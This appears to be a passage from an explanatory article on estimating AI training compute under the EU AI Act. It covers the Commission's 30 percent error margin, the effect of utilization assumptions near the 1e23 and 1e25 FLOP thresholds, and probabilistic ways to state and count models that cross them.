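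The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider to estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because a provider may have to make the estimate before training is complete. It also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

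The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also amend or withdraw them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update, dates the guidelines for general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. The later date may be a misprint or refer to a revised version, so providers should check the Commission's current text before relying on the 30 percent figure.

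The margin is a share of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 1e25 FLOP is within it if the true total is between 7e24 and 1.3e25. Any report between 7.7e24 and 1.4e25 is therefore compatible with a true total on either side of the 1e25 threshold, and this range extends further above the threshold than below it. The Act's presumption depends on the compute the provider actually used, so a provider that reports 9e24 could still fall under it.

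Unlike Epoch AI's intervals, the 30 percent margin has no probability attached. If "accurate within 30 percent" means a 90 percent chance of being within the margin, a log-normal estimate needs an error bar of about a factor of 1.35 or less. An estimate at the edge of Epoch AI's Confident grade, with an error bar of a factor of 3, has a 36 percent chance of being within the margin. The chance is 17 percent at the edge of Likely and 12 percent for a Speculative estimate.

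### Model B

The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models. A model generally counts if its training compute exceeds this and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The criterion is only indicative, so a speech-transcription model trained with 1e24 FLOP would not count if it can do nothing else, and a smaller model could count if it were unusually versatile.

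To justify 1e23, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with around one billion parameters. Six of the estimates are operation counts. The other two, for Model B and Model H, are hardware-based and assume 50 percent utilization.

Model B generates images, and its developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs. The Commission takes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s, slightly below the datasheet's 312:

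200,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 300e12 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.08e23 FLOP

At 30 percent utilization the same calculation gives 6.5e22 FLOP, which is below the 1e23 criterion, whereas the earlier figure is above it. The assumed utilization therefore determines whether the Commission would presume that Model B is a general-purpose model. The estimate reaches 1e23 FLOP at 46 percent utilization, so Epoch AI's 40 percent default, which gives 8.6e22, also falls below the criterion.

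A utilization assumption affects a model's legal status only when the compute estimate is close to a threshold. Model H, a language model, used 370,000 H100-hours, or 6.6e23 FLOP at 50 percent utilization. Its utilization would have to be under 8 percent for the total to fall below the 1e23 threshold, so the 50 percent default does not affect its status.

Other utilization assumptions would not have undermined the Commission's choice of 1e23 either. If both models had run at 30 percent utilization, the median of the eight estimates would still be about 1.6e23, because the six operation counts don't depend on utilization.

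An estimate that assumes 50 percent utilization meets the 30 percent margin only if real utilization was between 35 and 65 percent. DeepSeek-V3's 39 percent falls in that range, but Beam's steady 21 percent and the H100 fleet's average of 25 percent do not. A default of 30 percent covers real values from 21 to 39 percent, which fits the recent measurements better but still excludes the runs with the highest utilization.

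### Why developers can meet the margin and outsiders usually can't

A developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, so for a dense language model it can count the operations to within a few percent. It also logs the chips, running time and throughput, because compute is expensive enough to be worth tracking.

A developer can predict utilization fairly accurately before training. Sarkar and colleagues' calibrated MFU predictions have an average error of up to 15 percent, half of what the Commission allows. A provider may need such a prediction because it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 1e25 FLOP, and it may learn this before the run begins. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider should then submit the utilization it expects, along with the planned cluster and training time.

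An outsider has none of this. Even with the exact number of GPU-hours, an outsider who uses the 20 to 50 percent utilization range suggested earlier for dense language models has about a 73 percent chance of being within the margin. For a mixture-of-experts model, with a range of 10 to 40 percent, the chance is a little over half. If the chip count is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the duration by a factor of 2, the chance is about 45 percent, even with Epoch AI's narrow 30 to 50 percent utilization range.

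A developer with logs can still miss the margin if it multiplies the speed during steady running by the calendar length of the run, as the 1.6-fold error for Beam shows.

The Commission's definition of training compute causes other difficulties. For the 1e25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate training data that is not publicly available. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Providers do not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, the training of a separate model that scores responses, or recomputed activations.

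Chip counters include recomputation, so a provider that relies on them has to subtract it. Full recomputation adds a third to the count, which uses up most of the 30 percent margin. A provider that bought synthetic data by querying another company's model has a harder problem, because it can't see the logs of the hardware that did the work.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware-based estimate and an operation count, and take the harmonic mean of the two as the final figure. For estimates A and B, this is

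2 × A × B / (A + B)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller estimate than an ordinary average does. With 1.4e25 FLOP from one method and 7.5e24 from the other, the ordinary average is 1.08e25, the geometric mean is 1.02e25 and the harmonic mean is 9.8e24. Only the harmonic mean is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues say that combining the estimates makes the measurement more robust, but they don't explain why they prefer the harmonic mean. In a close case, it would favour the provider.

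Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. If a provider averages an exact operation count with a hardware-based figure that is twice as high, the result is 50% too high. Comparing the two figures is more useful, because a large gap points to a mistake in one of the calculations. The Commission does not require this comparison and lets providers choose either method.

Comparing the two estimates is a coarse check for under-reporting. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and they accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. So a provider that used 1.8e25 FLOP and declared 9e24 would be hard to catch.

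Erben and colleagues also consider asking cloud companies for data on their customers. In the simplest version, a regulator would multiply the peak performance of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed average utilization. They describe the result as an upper bound on the training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. It is an upper bound only if the assumed utilization is at least as high as the real one, so a regulator who wants an upper bound should assume 60 percent or more rather than a typical default such as 30 percent.

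### The probability of crossing a threshold

Because outsiders can't meet the 30 percent standard, "this model is below the threshold" is usually too strong a claim for them to make. They can state a probability instead. For a log-normal estimate with median M and a 90% error factor of k, the position of a threshold T on the bell curve is

z = 1.645 × ln(T / M) / ln k

The probability that the model exceeds T is the share of the bell curve above z, which any spreadsheet can calculate. With a median of 8e24 FLOP, a factor of 3 and a threshold of 1e25,

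z = 1.645 × 0.223 / 1.099 = 0.33

and the probability is about 37 percent. The table gives the chance of exceeding 1e25 for other medians, with the factors that correspond to Epoch AI's labels.

| Median estimate (FLOP) | Confident (factor of 3) | Likely (factor of 10) | Speculative (factor of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| 3e24 | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 8e24 | 37% | 44% | 46% |
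| 2e25 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5e25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

A wider error bar moves the probability that a model is over the threshold towards 50 percent, whether the estimate is above or below it. If a Speculative estimate is 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, there is about a one in eight chance that the model is over. If it is 5e25 FLOP, five times the threshold, there is more than a one in five chance that the model is under.

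The default utilization can change these probabilities a lot. Suppose the median of 8e24 came from a 30 percent default. A 40 percent default would raise the median to 1.07e25 and the chance of exceeding the threshold from 37 to 54 percent, while a 20 percent default would lower that chance to 17 percent. All three medians lie well inside one another's error bars, so a reader who looks only at the label would see no real disagreement among them.

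A useful threshold finding therefore includes the assumed utilization, the median, the interval and the probability of exceeding the threshold. For this example, an outsider could write: "Training compute was about 8e24 FLOP (90% interval 2.7e24 to 2.4e25), assuming 30 percent utilization. There is about a 37 percent chance that it exceeded 1e25 FLOP." The outsider should also name the least certain input and state whether the total includes text generated for reinforcement learning.

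When two methods disagree, it is better to give both probabilities than a single average, which would hide that the answer depends on which evidence the reader trusts. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 1e26 FLOP so that it covers only the most advanced models. For GPT-4.5, the hardware-based estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP, within a factor of 2.9, implies a 73 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. Epoch AI's score-based estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP, within a factor of 5, implies a 32 percent chance.

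### Counting the models above 1e25 FLOP

Such uncertainty makes it hard to count the models that the law covers. In a list through mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. It named 22 more that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out, either because their intervals include the threshold or because too little is known to make an estimate. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55.

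The list of 33 models is also uncertain. Epoch AI grades its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and only nine are high-precision. Another eight models have no FLOP figure at all. Of the 25 with a figure, 14 are within a factor of 3 of the threshold, and six are between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25. Inflection-2's reported 1.0e25 equals the threshold, but the law requires a model to exceed it.

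Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives a better count than sorting models by their medians. If each of the 22 doubtful models had a 20 percent chance of being above it, they would add about 4.4 to the summed probabilities of the 33. Some of the 33 would count as much less than one model each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score-based estimate of 1.6e25 and an error factor of 5, would count as roughly 0.7.

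Forecasts of the cumulative number of models above 1e25 FLOP have even wider intervals. Erben and colleagues projected this number for three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.
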